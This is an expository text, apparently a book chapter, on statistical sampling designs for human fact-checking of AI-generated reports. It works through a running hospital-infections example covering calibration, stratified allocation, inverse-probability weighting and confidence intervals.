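A score is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual error rates, so that about 10% of the claims with a predicted risk of 10% are wrong. Calibration is separate from ranking. A score that gave every claim in the report on hospital infections a risk of 7.2% would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless for choosing which claims to check.

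A score can also rank claims well but be poorly calibrated. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, a graph-based score called PageRank had the highest AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Pro's science and geography answers, but its average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was above 0.6 throughout the study. PageRank divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the graph, so with dozens of claims, every score is close to zero, even though most of the claims are correct. Most of the other claim scores had a smaller gap, but few had one below 0.1.

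Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. The reviewer can group claims by score, measure the error rate in a checked sample from each group, and use that rate as the probability that a claim in the group is wrong. This keeps the order of the groups but cannot distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones with the same score.

### Finding errors at the top of the list

AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a reviewer who can make 100 checks may see only the top tenth. Suppose a second risk score for the report on hospital infections ranks 517 correct claims as the least risky and gives the other 483 claims the same higher score. Its AUROC is 0.78, the same as the original score's. But all 72 errors are among those 483 claims, so checking 100 of them would find about 15 errors, half as many as with the original score.

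Song and colleagues found a similar difference in practice. They simulated a system that flags the most suspicious 5% of comments for a person to check. PremiseCheck's flags found errors two to three times as often as random selection, while GPT-5.5 did little better than random despite a similar AUROC. (This version of PremiseCheck asked Jev each question in 16 ways, which gave it an AUROC of 0.657 against 0.632.) Most of PremiseCheck's flags were still false alarms. Random selection finds an error 4.8% of the time, so only about 10% to 14% of PremiseCheck's flags were correct.

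The researchers also simulated an area chair, the person who oversees a paper's reviews, reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper. Among papers with at least one error, the chair would find an error in 40% of them using PremiseCheck and 29% using GPT-5.5. For these results, each system judged all the comments in a review together.

To find errors, a reviewer should therefore choose the score with the highest hit rate among the top-ranked segments, counting only as many as the budget allows them to check. Calibration doesn't matter for this, because only the order affects which claims get checked. Dividing checks between groups of claims requires roughly accurate probabilities for all the claims. If the low-risk group in the report on hospital infections had a true error rate of 10% instead of the predicted 2%, it would contain 60 errors rather than 12, and a plan based on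 the prediction would check too few of its claims. The second score could be valuable for dividing checks, despite its poor hit rate, because it identifies a large part of the report that needs little attention.

### Weighting by harm

The expected harm of leaving a claim unchecked is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose a publication year in a footnote has a 30% chance of being wrong, with a harm of 1, and an infection rate in the summary has a 5% chance, with a harm of 10. The expected harms are 0.3 and 0.5, so the reviewer should check the infection rate first.

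Calibration matters here too. If a badly calibrated score put the two risks at 90% and 2%, the claims would stay in the same order of risk, but the products would be 0.9 and 0.2, so the reviewer would check the footnote first.

The harm values usually have to come from the people who will use the report. Automatic measures of importance can help, but importance is not quite the same as harm. *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) weights each claim by its relevance and importance to the user's question. A wrong drug dose mentioned in passing could get a low weight under this method, even though it could injure a patient.

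Wanner and colleagues built their test from 6,733 questions whose answers they had minimally altered to falsify or leave out key information. Existing measures of factual accuracy, which count all claims equally, were insensitive to these changes. A risk score can give extra weight to a falsified claim, but it can't lead the reviewer to a missing one, because only claims in the output receive scores.

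## Dividing claims into groups and allotting the checks

The risk score sorts the 1,000 claims in the report on hospital infections into three groups, and the reviewer has to decide how many of the 100 checks each group gets. Statisticians call each separately sampled group a *stratum* (plural *strata*) and the rule for dividing the checks an *allocation*. Sampling the groups separately lets the reviewer check a larger share of the risky claims and still get an unbiased estimate of the error rate for the whole report.

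### The stratified estimate

The reviewer draws a simple random sample from each group, works out the share of checked claims that are wrong, and weights that share by the group's size. If group $h$ has $N_h$ of the report's $N$ claims and $\hat p_h$ is the error rate in its sample, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h .$$

Suppose the reviewer checks 21 high-risk, 41 medium-risk and 38 low-risk claims and finds 6, 4 and 1 errors. The raw error rate is 11%, which is too high because the sample contains so many high-risk claims. The weighted estimate is

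$$0.1 \times \tfrac{6}{21} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{4}{41} + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{38} \approx 7.4\%.$$

This estimate is unbiased because every claim within a group is equally likely to be checked. Over repeated draws, $\hat p_h$ averages to the group's true rate, $p_h$. The weights are fixed, so the weighted sum averages to the true rate for the whole report. The argument requires at least one check in every group, and the reviewer has to fix the number of checks before seeing any verdicts. Even with a useless risk score, the estimate would still be unbiased, but it would be no more precise than one from simple random sampling.

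The reviewer can group the claims by anything known before people check them, such as claim type, position or the score itself. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, prove this for essays that a language model has already graded. Researchers can group the essays by the model's grades, but not by the human grades they are about to collect.

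### Three allocations

The precision of the estimate depends on how much the verdicts vary within each group. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the standard deviation in group $h$ is $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, or 0.46, 0.30 and 0.14 in the three groups. With $n_h$ checks in group $h$, and ignoring the finite population correction, the squared standard error is

$$\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

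*Proportional allocation* gives each group the same share of the checks as it has of the claims, which here means 10, 30 and 60 checks. The standard error is 2.44 percentage points, compared with 2.58 for simple random sampling. It is smaller because proportional allocation fixes the mix of claims, whereas a simple random sample might contain 5 high-risk claims or 15.

A better plan takes account of the variation. One more check in group $h$ lowers the squared standard error by about $(N_h S_h / N n_h)^2$. If this reduction were larger in one group than in another, moving a check to that group would improve the estimate. At the best plan the reductions are therefore equal, which means that $N_h S_h / n_h$ is the same in every group. The result is *Neyman allocation*:

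$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}.$$

For the report on hospital infections, this plan allots about 21, 41 and 38 checks to the three groups and gives a standard error of 2.20 points. Simple random sampling would need about 138 checks to match that. Checkers would also find about 11 errors under this plan, compared with 7 under either of the other two.

High-risk claims are fifteen times as likely to be wrong as low-risk ones, but under Neyman allocation the reviewer checks them only about 3.3 times as often (21% of high-risk claims against 6% of low-risk ones). The low-risk group still needs many checks because any mistake in estimating its error rate affects 60% of the report.

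A reviewer might instead divide the checks in proportion to the number of errors expected in each group, giving about 42, 42 and 17. This plan has a standard error of 2.58 points, the same as simple random sampling, but finds about 17 errors instead of 7. The two standard errors are equal for any set of groups, as long as the predicted rates are right. The plan is also better than keeping half the checks for the riskiest claims and half for a random sample, which finds 18 errors but has a standard error of 3.7 points.

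Some checks also take longer than others. If a check in group $h$ takes time $c_h$, the reviewer should equalise the reduction in variance per unit of time, which makes $n_h$ proportional to $N_h S_h / \sqrt{c_h}$. Suppose a high-risk claim takes four times as long to check as any other, and the reviewer has time for 100 ordinary checks. The rule gives about 9 checks to the high-risk group and 33 and 31 to the other two, with a standard error of 2.66 points. Neyman allocation that ignores the differences in time would use half the time on 13 high-risk claims, and its standard error would be about 2.8 points, no better than proportional allocation.

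The second rule is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* compared stratified sampling with "purposive selection", in which investigators choose the units deliberately. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a bitter dispute over who first obtained some of the basic results of sampling theory, but they defend the importance of Neyman's paper. *Sample survey theory and methods* credits P. C. Mahalanobis, who ran crop surveys in India, with a rigorous treatment of survey costs in 1944. William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques*, first published in 1953, covers all three allocations.

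### When the predicted error rates are wrong

The Neyman plan above takes $S_h$ from the predicted error rates. If 10% of the claims in the low-risk group are wrong rather than the predicted 2%, as in the earlier example of a badly calibrated score, the error rate of the whole report is 12%. The table gives the standard error of each plan in percentage points.

| Plan | High, medium and low-risk checks | Predictions right | Low-risk group 10% wrong |
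|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | varies | 2.58 | 3.25 |
| Proportional | 10, 30, 60 | 2.44 | 3.19 |
| Neyman, from predictions | 21, 41, 38 | 2.20 | 3.39 |
| Halfway between the last two | 16, 35, 49 | 2.25 | 3.20 |

The Neyman plan is now the worst of the four because it moved 22 checks out of the low-risk group, which contains half of the errors. Its estimate is still unbiased and would average 12% over repeated draws, but it varies more from draw to draw than if the reviewer had ignored the risk score. Proportional allocation gives a less variable estimate than simple random sampling in both cases because it depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on the predicted rates.

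Even the best plan, which requires knowing the true rates, would have had a standard error of 3.16 points, barely below the 3.19 of proportional allocation. The halfway plan keeps most of the advantage of Neyman allocation if the predictions are right and loses almost no precision if they are wrong.

### Tests on data with complete human verdicts

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared allocations on data that people had already judged in full. For each allocation, they revealed only the human verdicts it would have sampled and compared the resulting estimate with the answer from the complete data.

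Three of the datasets record which of two chatbot responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 comparisons), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two language models, Mistral and Qwen, supplied the automatic scores. The fourth, AttributedQA, is closer to a fact-check. It has 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. Each answer has a human verdict on whether the cited evidence supports it and a score from an automatic checker called AutoAIS. In the main tests, the researchers could see a quarter of the human verdicts under each plan. They sorted the items by score and divided them into ten groups of equal size, separately within any existing categories, such as types of task.

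They measured *mean-squared error*, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. For an unbiased estimate, this is the square of the standard error, so halving the mean-squared error helps about as much as doubling the number of checks.

Grouping by score, with proportional allocation, cut the mean-squared error by about 32% to 66% for the AttributedQA systems and by 7% to 38% in the preference data, compared with sampling that ignored the scores. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in them. In the report on hospital infections, the cut is only 11%, because most claims in every group are correct, so the groups differ less. Using the scores again to correct the estimate, with the best fixed linear correction, would have removed only another 1% to 5% of the error.

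Unequal allocation was much less reliable. To predict how much the verdicts would vary in each group, Liu and colleagues adapted a rule from Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. The method in that paper, StratPPI, combines human labels with an autorater's verdicts and treats the autorater's confidence as if it were a true probability. If the autorater gives item $i$ a probability $f_i$ of being correct, the predicted variance in a group is

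$$\hat\sigma_h^2 = \text{average of } f_i(1-f_i) + \text{variance of } f_i ,$$

and $n_h$ is proportional to $N_h\hat\sigma_h$. The first term covers doubt about each item and the second covers differences between items. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the sum simplifies to $\bar f(1-\bar f)$, where $\bar f$ is the group's average probability. This is the same calculation as the Neyman plan for the report on hospital infections, with predicted rates in place of true ones.

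The rule lowered the mean-squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems compared with proportional allocation. The effects ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. In the preference data, they ranged only from a 7.1% decrease to a 3.9% increase.

The largest cut was for a system called RTR-2. Within each of its five lowest-scoring groups, the human verdicts were all the same, so the checks there were wasted, and the rule moved most of them to groups where the verdicts varied.

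The largest rise was for a system called Post + reranking. AutoAIS gave the answers in this system's top-scoring group probabilities close to 1, which implied that almost every human verdict would be positive, but only 77% were. The rule cut this group's quota from 25 checks to 5, and the group's contribution to the squared standard error rose about sixfold. The same failure occurred in the low-risk group with a true error rate of 10%, but it was more severe here because the scores were closer to certainty.

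Overconfidence seems to be a general problem for this rule. When Liu and colleagues pushed the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1, the error rose in 26 of 27 combinations of data and scores. Moving the probabilities towards the middle lowered the error in 20 of the 27, probably in part because it brought the allocation closer to proportional in 25.

Fisch and colleagues reported mostly good results for the rule. On a set of 2,727 machine-written summaries, their full method needed about 300 human ratings to match the precision of 600 ratings analysed without an autorater. Stratification and the autorater's verdicts both contributed to this reduction, so it can't be attributed to the allocation rule alone. On Chatbot Arena, where the autorater's confidence was poorly calibrated, the rule became too aggressive as the number of human labels grew. A bad allocation makes the estimate less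 precise but does not bias it.

More accurate score estimates for individual systems did not always lead to better decisions. Liu and colleagues tested how often the estimates would identify the best of the 19 AttributedQA systems with 250 checks per system. The success rate was 99.1% with proportional allocation and 97.2% with the confidence-based rule, even though the rule estimated most systems' scores more accurately. Choosing the best system depends on the differences between systems, especially the top few. The rule worsened the estimates most for two systems that used reranking, one of which was the true best.

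Liu and colleagues recommend that reviewers without relevant past verdicts start with proportional allocation within score groups. For the report on hospital infections, that means 10, 30 and 60 checks. A reviewer who has checked similar reports by the same system has more reason to move towards the Neyman plan.

### Learning the allocation from a pilot

A reviewer with no past verdicts could use some of the checks for a *pilot*, a small first sample that shows how much the verdicts vary in each group. Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the checks for this, or two per group if that was more. For the report on hospital infections, a proportional pilot would have 20 checks, with 2 in the high-risk group, 6 in the medium and 12 in the low.

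Such a pilot is too small to be much use. The two high-risk verdicts differ in only 42% of pilots. The chance of finding any error is 47% in the medium-risk sample and 22% in the low-risk sample. All three groups show some variation in only about 4% of pilots. In the rest, at least one group has an estimated standard deviation of zero, and Neyman's formula would give it no further checks.

*When and How to Pilot* (2026) analyses this weakness in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. The usual procedure puts the pilot's estimates into Neyman's formula as if they were the true values. This works well with large pilots, but in a small one an estimated standard deviation can be close to zero by chance, which can leave one arm with very few people and make the final result very imprecise.

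Even when no estimate is close to zero, noise in the pilot can outweigh the benefit of unequal allocation. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, calculated when an equal split between treatment and control does better than an allocation based on the pilot. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, it does so whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.23. In the first ten completed experiments they examined from a registry of economics trials, the two standard deviations were often similar.

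The groups in the report on hospital infections differ more than that. The standard deviation in the high-risk group is 1.5 times that in the medium-risk group and 3.3 times that in the low-risk group. But Cai and Rafi also found that small pilots do worse when outcomes have heavy tails, where rare, extreme values account for much of the variance. Rare errors cause a similar problem, because most small samples contain none, and a sample that does contain one gives far too high an estimate of the error rate.

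Reusing the pilot verdicts in the final estimate can also introduce bias. Suppose 10% of the claims in the low-risk group are wrong, and the reviewer starts by checking 10 of them. If all 10 are correct, the reviewer checks only 5 more. If any are wrong, the reviewer checks 40 more. A pilot with no errors therefore supplies 10 of the 15 verdicts in the final average, while a pilot with errors supplies only 10 of 50. Over repeated draws, the estimated error rate averages 8.4% instead of the true 10%.

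One unbiased alternative treats the pilot claims as known and uses only the second wave to estimate the rate among the rest. This gives the pilot verdicts very little weight, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it raised the mean squared error by about 19% even when the final allocation was proportional. A second alternative combines the two waves with weights fixed before the pilot. It matches an ordinary stratified sample when the allocation is proportional and stays unbiased otherwise.

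Neither method made the pilot worthwhile. When Liu and colleagues used pilot results to set the remaining quotas, the first method beat plain proportional allocation for none of the 19 AttributedQA systems, and the second beat it for one. Simple averaging beat it for 14, despite a bias of up to 1.8 percentage points, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

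Ignoring the pilot's verdicts when setting the quotas worked better. A fifth of the checks followed proportional allocation, the rest followed the confidence-based rule, and the estimate used them all. This version had a lower error than the pilot-based quotas for all 19 systems and a lower error than proportional allocation for 17. The proportional part reduced the rise in error for Post + reranking from 72% to 25%.

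The pilot did help when the researchers gave it less influence by averaging its quotas with the confidence-based ones. This lowered the error further for 17 of the 19 systems, typically by about 7%, but helped in only one of eight cases in the preference data. With the averaged quotas, the confidence intervals for AttributedQA were also still too narrow, containing the true value 88% to 94% of the time.

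### How many groups, and how few checks in each

Claims in narrower groups are more alike, which makes the estimate more precise, but each group gets fewer checks. Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions. When Liu and colleagues reduced the AttributedQA budget to 50 checks per system, two score groups cut the mean-squared error by 16% to 62%, five groups by 27% to 63% and ten by 32% to 66%.

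Too many groups can make the estimate worse. HelpSteer3 has four types of task, so ten score groups within each type made 40 groups. With 100 checks, 30 of those groups got only two each, and the estimate based on Qwen's scores was slightly less accurate than with five score groups per type. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten, or fewer when the budget is small.

One check per group is enough for an unbiased estimate, but the reviewer needs at least two to calculate how much the verdicts vary. Liu and colleagues therefore set a minimum of two. With a pilot, the minimum applies to each wave, so ten groups need at least 40 checks.

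Two checks in a group are enough to calculate a standard error, but not a reliable one. Even 38 checks of the low-risk group in the report on hospital infections have a 46% chance of finding no errors. The usual formula would then give that group a variance of zero, and the reported standard error would be too small. In Liu and colleagues' tests of pilot-based quotas, the variance estimates were right on average but usually too low, with a median of 55% to 75% of the true value, depending on the system.

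*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition or measure being evaluated. A reviewer who wants to report a separate error rate for each risk group could follow this by making 30, 30 and 40 checks in the three groups. If the predictions were right, the standard error for the whole report would be 2.27 points, only slightly above the 2.20 of the Neyman plan, because small departures from the best allocation raise the standard error very little.

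### How many human reviews to plan for

So far the budget has been fixed at 100 checks. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the precision an evaluator wants and works out how many human reviews are needed when a language model has also rated every item. The answer depends on $R^2$, the squared correlation between the human and automatic ratings. Suppose $n^*$ human reviews would be enough without any automatic ratings. With automatic ratings of $N$ items, Kim's variance formula gives the number of human reviews as

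$$n = \frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/n^* - R^2}.$$

If $n^*$ is 200 and $R^2$ is 0.7, automatically rating 2,000 items reduces the number of human reviews needed to 65. Rating more items helps less and less, because the number needed never falls below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here. If $R^2$ is only 0.1, an evaluator who would need 100 human reviews without automatic ratings still needs 95 with 200 automatic ratings and 92 with 400.

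Kim also considers an example with two groups of 500 items in which the model is more reliable in one group ($R^2$ of 0.8) than in the other (0.3). The target is again the precision of 200 human reviews. The smallest plan that meets it has 94 reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Kim contrasts this with a plan that needs 195, but that plan puts most of its reviews in the group where the model is more reliable. By the same formula, a single sampling rate for both groups needs about 101 reviews, so unequal allocation itself reduces the number by about 7%. The largest such reduction in the cases Kim examined was 12.9%, when $R^2$ was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other.

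These calculations rely on an estimate of $R^2$, usually from a pilot. If the estimate is too high, the evaluator will plan too few reviews and miss the target. Kim suggests using a deliberately low value, or repeating the calculation over a plausible range.

Kim argues that even an automatic rater with a modest $R^2$ saves some human reviews, while *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against any judge whose $R^2$ is below 0.2. That threshold is for correcting an estimate with the judge's verdicts, and a score below it can still help allocate checks. In the report on hospital infections, the squared correlation between the predicted error rate of a claim's group and the claim's verdict is only about 0.11, because most claims are correct even in the high-risk group. If the predicted rates were right, Neyman allocation based on the same groups would still need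 only about 72 checks to match the precision of 100 random ones.

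## Giving each claim its own chance of being checked, and reweighting the results

Sampling by group treats two claims alike if they share a group, even when one has a predicted risk of 12% and the other 8%. A reviewer can use these differences in risk by giving each claim its own inclusion probability, written $\pi_i$ for claim $i$. In *Poisson sampling*, software selects each claim independently with probability $\pi_i$, and the reviewer checks the selected claims. Riskier claims get higher probabilities and are overrepresented in the sample, so the reviewer has to correct for this when estimating the error rate.

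### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The standard correction comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Let $y_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimated number of errors in the whole report is

$$\hat T = \sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

and dividing by the number of claims gives the error rate. An error found at $\pi_i = 0.1$ counts as ten errors because, on average, the reviewer misses nine like it for each one found.

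Suppose that in the report on hospital infections, $\pi_i$ is 23.4% for high-risk claims, 13.5% for medium-risk claims and 6.0% for low-risk claims. An error then counts as 4.3, 7.4 or 16.6 errors, depending on its group. The software selects 97 claims, and the reviewer finds 7 high-risk errors, 4 medium-risk errors and 1 low-risk error. The raw error rate is 12 in 97, or 12%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

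$$7 \times 4.28 + 4 \times 7.42 + 1 \times 16.58 \approx 76 \text{ errors, or } 7.6\%.$$

The proof that this estimate is unbiased takes two lines. Let $I_i$ be 1 if the software selects claim $i$ and 0 if it does not, so that $I_i$ averages $\pi_i$ over repeated draws. Then

$$\hat T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

$$E[\hat T] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

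The proof doesn't require an accurate risk score, because the score enters it only through $\pi_i$, which cancels. Even a score that rates the safest claims as the riskiest gives an unbiased estimate, provided that the reviewer divides by the probabilities the software actually used. The proof also doesn't require independent draws, so it covers designs that fix the number of checks.

A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Popular posts and posts with high risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, and a closely related estimator corrects for this. In a simulation with 300,000 artificial posts, the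 researchers made the risk score progressively worse. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence interval became 27% wider with a moderately degraded score and 63% wider with a severely degraded one.

### Choosing the probabilities

When the software draws each claim independently, the variance of $I_i$ is $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, and the variance of the estimated total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right).$$

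Only wrong claims contribute to the variance, and they contribute more when $\pi_i$ is smaller. With a uniform $\pi_i$ of 10%, each of the 72 errors in the report contributes 9, for a total of 648. The standard error is the square root of that, 25.5 errors, or 2.55 percentage points on the error rate.

The reviewer doesn't know $y_i$ in advance, but if the risk scores are right, $y_i^2$ has an expected value of $p_i$, the predicted risk. The task is then to minimise $\sum p_i/\pi_i$ while keeping the expected number of checks, $\sum \pi_i$, equal to the budget $n$. Raising $\pi_i$ slightly reduces the sum at a rate of $p_i/\pi_i^2$. As with Neyman allocation, the best plan makes this rate equal for every claim, which gives the *square-root rule*:

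$$\pi_i = n\,\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}} .$$

If the formula gives a claim a probability above 1, the reviewer always checks that claim and divides the rest of the budget among the others. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) derives a more general version that also covers ratios such as precision and recall. The rule can also account for harm. If $y_i$ for a wrong claim is the harm $h_i$ the error would do, rather than 1, the best $\pi_i$ is proportional to $h_i\sqrt{p_i}$.

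The probabilities of 23.4%, 13.5% and 6.0% in the earlier example came from this rule. The table compares it with a uniform rule and with a rule that makes $\pi_i$ directly proportional to $p_i$. The standard errors are in percentage points, and the last column is again for the case where 10% of low-risk claims are wrong rather than 2%.

| Rule | $\pi_i$ for high, medium and low risk | Errors found, on average | Standard error, predictions right | Standard error, low-risk group 10% wrong |
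|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10%, 10%, 10% | 7 | 2.55 | 3.29 |
| Square root | 23.4%, 13.5%, 6.0% | 12 | 2.19 | 3.50 |
| Proportional to risk | 41.7%, 13.9%, 2.8% | 17 | 2.55 | 4.82 |

The proportional rule finds the most errors, but it measures the error rate no better than uniform sampling. This is not a coincidence of the example. Let $T = \sum p_i$ be the expected number of errors. Under uniform sampling, $\pi_i = n/N$ and

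$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{N}{n} = \frac{NT}{n}.$$

Under proportional sampling, $\pi_i = np_i/T$ and

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{T}{np_i} = \frac{NT}{n}.$$

The two are equal when the scores are right, every $p_i$ is above zero and no $\pi_i$ exceeds 1. The extra precision on risky claims then exactly offsets the precision lost on safe ones.

Proportional rules are nevertheless common. For yes-or-no labels, *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) suggests sampling in proportion to the predicted chance that a model's answer is wrong. Its method also uses the model's answers to make the estimate more precise. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses a similar rule to choose which machine-labelled texts people should check, with 10% uniform sampling mixed in for stability.

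Weighting the sample too heavily by the risk score can make the estimate much less precise than ignoring the score would. Dobi and colleagues raised the score to a power before using it as a sampling weight. Going from a power of 0, which ignores the score, to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. A power of 2 narrowed it by about another 15%, but a power of 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as a power of 1. At a power of 4, a few posts with tiny inclusion probabilities dominated the estimate.

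The square-root rule also becomes less precise if the score misses errors. In the last column of the table, it does slightly worse than uniform sampling. Yilmaz and colleagues found that using a model's own probabilities directly made the sampling overconfident, so they replaced each probability $p$ with $0.9p + 0.05$, which pulls extreme values towards one half. In the report on hospital infections, this adjustment would raise the standard error from 2.19 to 2.26 if the predictions were right, but lower it from 3.50 to 3.26 if 10% of low-risk claims were wrong.

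### Rare errors with large weights

An error found in a claim with $\pi_i = 0.01$ adds 100 errors to the estimate, or 10 percentage points in a report of 1,000 claims. If the report contains one such error, the estimate is right on average, but it will be one error too low in the 99 draws out of 100 where the reviewer misses the error, and 99 errors too high in the draw where the reviewer finds it.

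Khan and Ugander (2021) give an extreme example in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, with ten units that all have the value 1. Nine have an inclusion probability of one half, and the tenth has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the sample contains four of the nine, the estimated average is 0.8. If it also contains the tenth, the estimate jumps to about 10,000.

The *Hájek estimator* avoids this by dividing by an estimate of the number of claims instead of the known number:

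$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{\text{checked}} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{checked}} 1/\pi_i}.$$

A claim with a large weight now adds to the bottom of the fraction as well as the top. In Khan and Ugander's example, the estimate is always 1. The estimated error rate cannot exceed 100%, and it adjusts for draws that happen to select too many or too few claims. If the 97 checks described earlier covered 22 high-risk, 39 medium-risk and 36 low-risk claims, the weights would add up to 980 and the estimate would be 7.8% rather than 7.6%.

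The Hájek estimator has a small bias. Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, show that it is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, w_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{n}{N\pi_i},$$

where $n$ is the expected number of checks. The bias therefore shrinks as the sample grows. Under the square-root rule, it is about 0.04 percentage points upwards in the report on hospital infections, which is negligible beside a standard error of 2 points.

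Textbooks often recommend the Hájek estimator for its lower variance, but in risk-based checking this advantage is small and can disappear. Its variance formula replaces $y_i$ with $y_i - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the true error rate, so correct claims also add to the variance. For the report on hospital infections, the standard error falls from 2.55 to 2.45 points under uniform sampling and from 2.19 to 2.17 under the square-root rule, but rises from 2.55 to 2.60 under the proportional rule. Khan and Ugander explain that the Hájek estimator works best when units with high values have low inclusion probabilities. A useful risk score does the opposite, giving wrong claims high probabilities. They propose a mixture of the two estimators that is never worse than either in large samples. The best mixture would give a standard error of 2.14 points under the square-root rule, but a reviewer would have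 to estimate that mixture from about a dozen errors.

Another response is *weight trimming*, which caps the weights. With a cap of 10, each low-risk error in the example counts as 10 errors instead of 16.6. The estimate is then about half a point too low on average, but it varies less, so its typical distance from the truth falls from 2.19 points to 1.95. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) describes the same trade-off in clinical trials, where moderate trimming tends to help most in small samples.

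Trimming gives too little weight to errors that the risk score failed to predict. If 10% of low-risk claims are wrong and the true overall error rate is 12%, the trimmed estimate averages 9.6%. For a single report, the estimate is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points with or without trimming. Averaging over 30 similar reports, however, would reduce the trimmed estimate's standard error to about 0.5 points but leave its bias at 2.4 points. Ma and Wang (2018) show in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* that this kind of bias can invalidate the usual confidence intervals even in large samples. A reviewer who controls the sampling can avoid the problem by setting a minimum for $\pi_i$ before drawing the sample.

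### Fixing the number of checks

Selecting each claim independently makes the workload unpredictable. Under the square-root rule, the number of selected claims averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9, so selecting 115 would not be unusual. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a method that controlled only the expected number of checks went over budget in about 48% of runs. They warn that stopping at the limit changes the selection rule, so the original probabilities no longer apply.

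Several designs select exactly 100 claims. In *rejective sampling*, the software repeats the independent draws until they select that many. *Learning from Survey Training Samples* (2016) notes that practitioners often prefer this to plain Poisson sampling. Discarding the other samples slightly changes the inclusion probabilities, so the software has to recalculate them. Systematic sampling keeps the original probabilities. The software lays the claims end to end along a line, giving claim $i$ a length of $\pi_i$, so that the line has length 100. It picks a random starting point in the first unit of length and takes the claim at that point and at every whole unit after it. However, systematic sampling has no simple unbiased estimate of the variance.

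A stratified sample also has a fixed size, and for the report on hospital infections it is more precise than independent draws. The standard error of 2.20 given earlier for Neyman allocation left out the finite population correction. With the correction it is 2.06, compared with 2.19 for the square-root rule. The example has only three distinct scores, so individual probabilities add no information beyond the groups.

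Real scores vary within groups, but that may not be enough to change the ranking. Liu and colleagues tested two methods that give each item its own probability and also use the automatic scores to correct the estimate. Both aimed for 250 checks per system, as did a simple design with ten score groups and proportional allocation. One method had a lower error than the simple design for 7 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, and the other for 4. The second method beat its own version with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19, so its selective sampling helped, but less than grouping by score did.

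Individual probabilities of being checked are more useful when the segments arrive one at a time. A reviewer monitoring an agent can decide whether to check each step as the agent takes it, without waiting for the full log.

### Confidence intervals when few errors turn up

To report a margin of error, the reviewer has to estimate the variance from the checked claims. For independent draws, an unbiased estimate is

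$$\sum_{\text{checked}} y_i\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i^2},$$

and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the estimate. In the draw with 12 errors, the estimated standard error is 2.3 points, and the single low-risk error accounts for almost half of the variance. If the software had not selected that claim, the estimated rate would have dropped from 7.6% to 6.0% and its standard error to 1.7 points. Draws that underestimate the error rate therefore tend to understate their own uncertainty as well.

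Under the square-root rule, 47% of draws contain no low-risk error. If the predictions are right, the usual 95% interval contains the true error rate in about 93% of draws under uniform sampling, 92% under the square-root rule and 85% under the proportional rule. When the interval misses, it nearly always lies entirely below the true rate, which is the worse direction for someone deciding whether to publish.

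Liu and colleagues found the same problem in a two-wave design where the estimate and its estimated variance were both unbiased. Depending on the system, the intervals contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. When they kept the estimates but replaced the estimated variances with values calculated from all the human verdicts, this rose to between 94% and 95%. Fixing the quotas in advance does not always prevent the problem. With 100 checks and quotas based on the automatic scores, the intervals for Post + reranking contained the true value 86% of the time.

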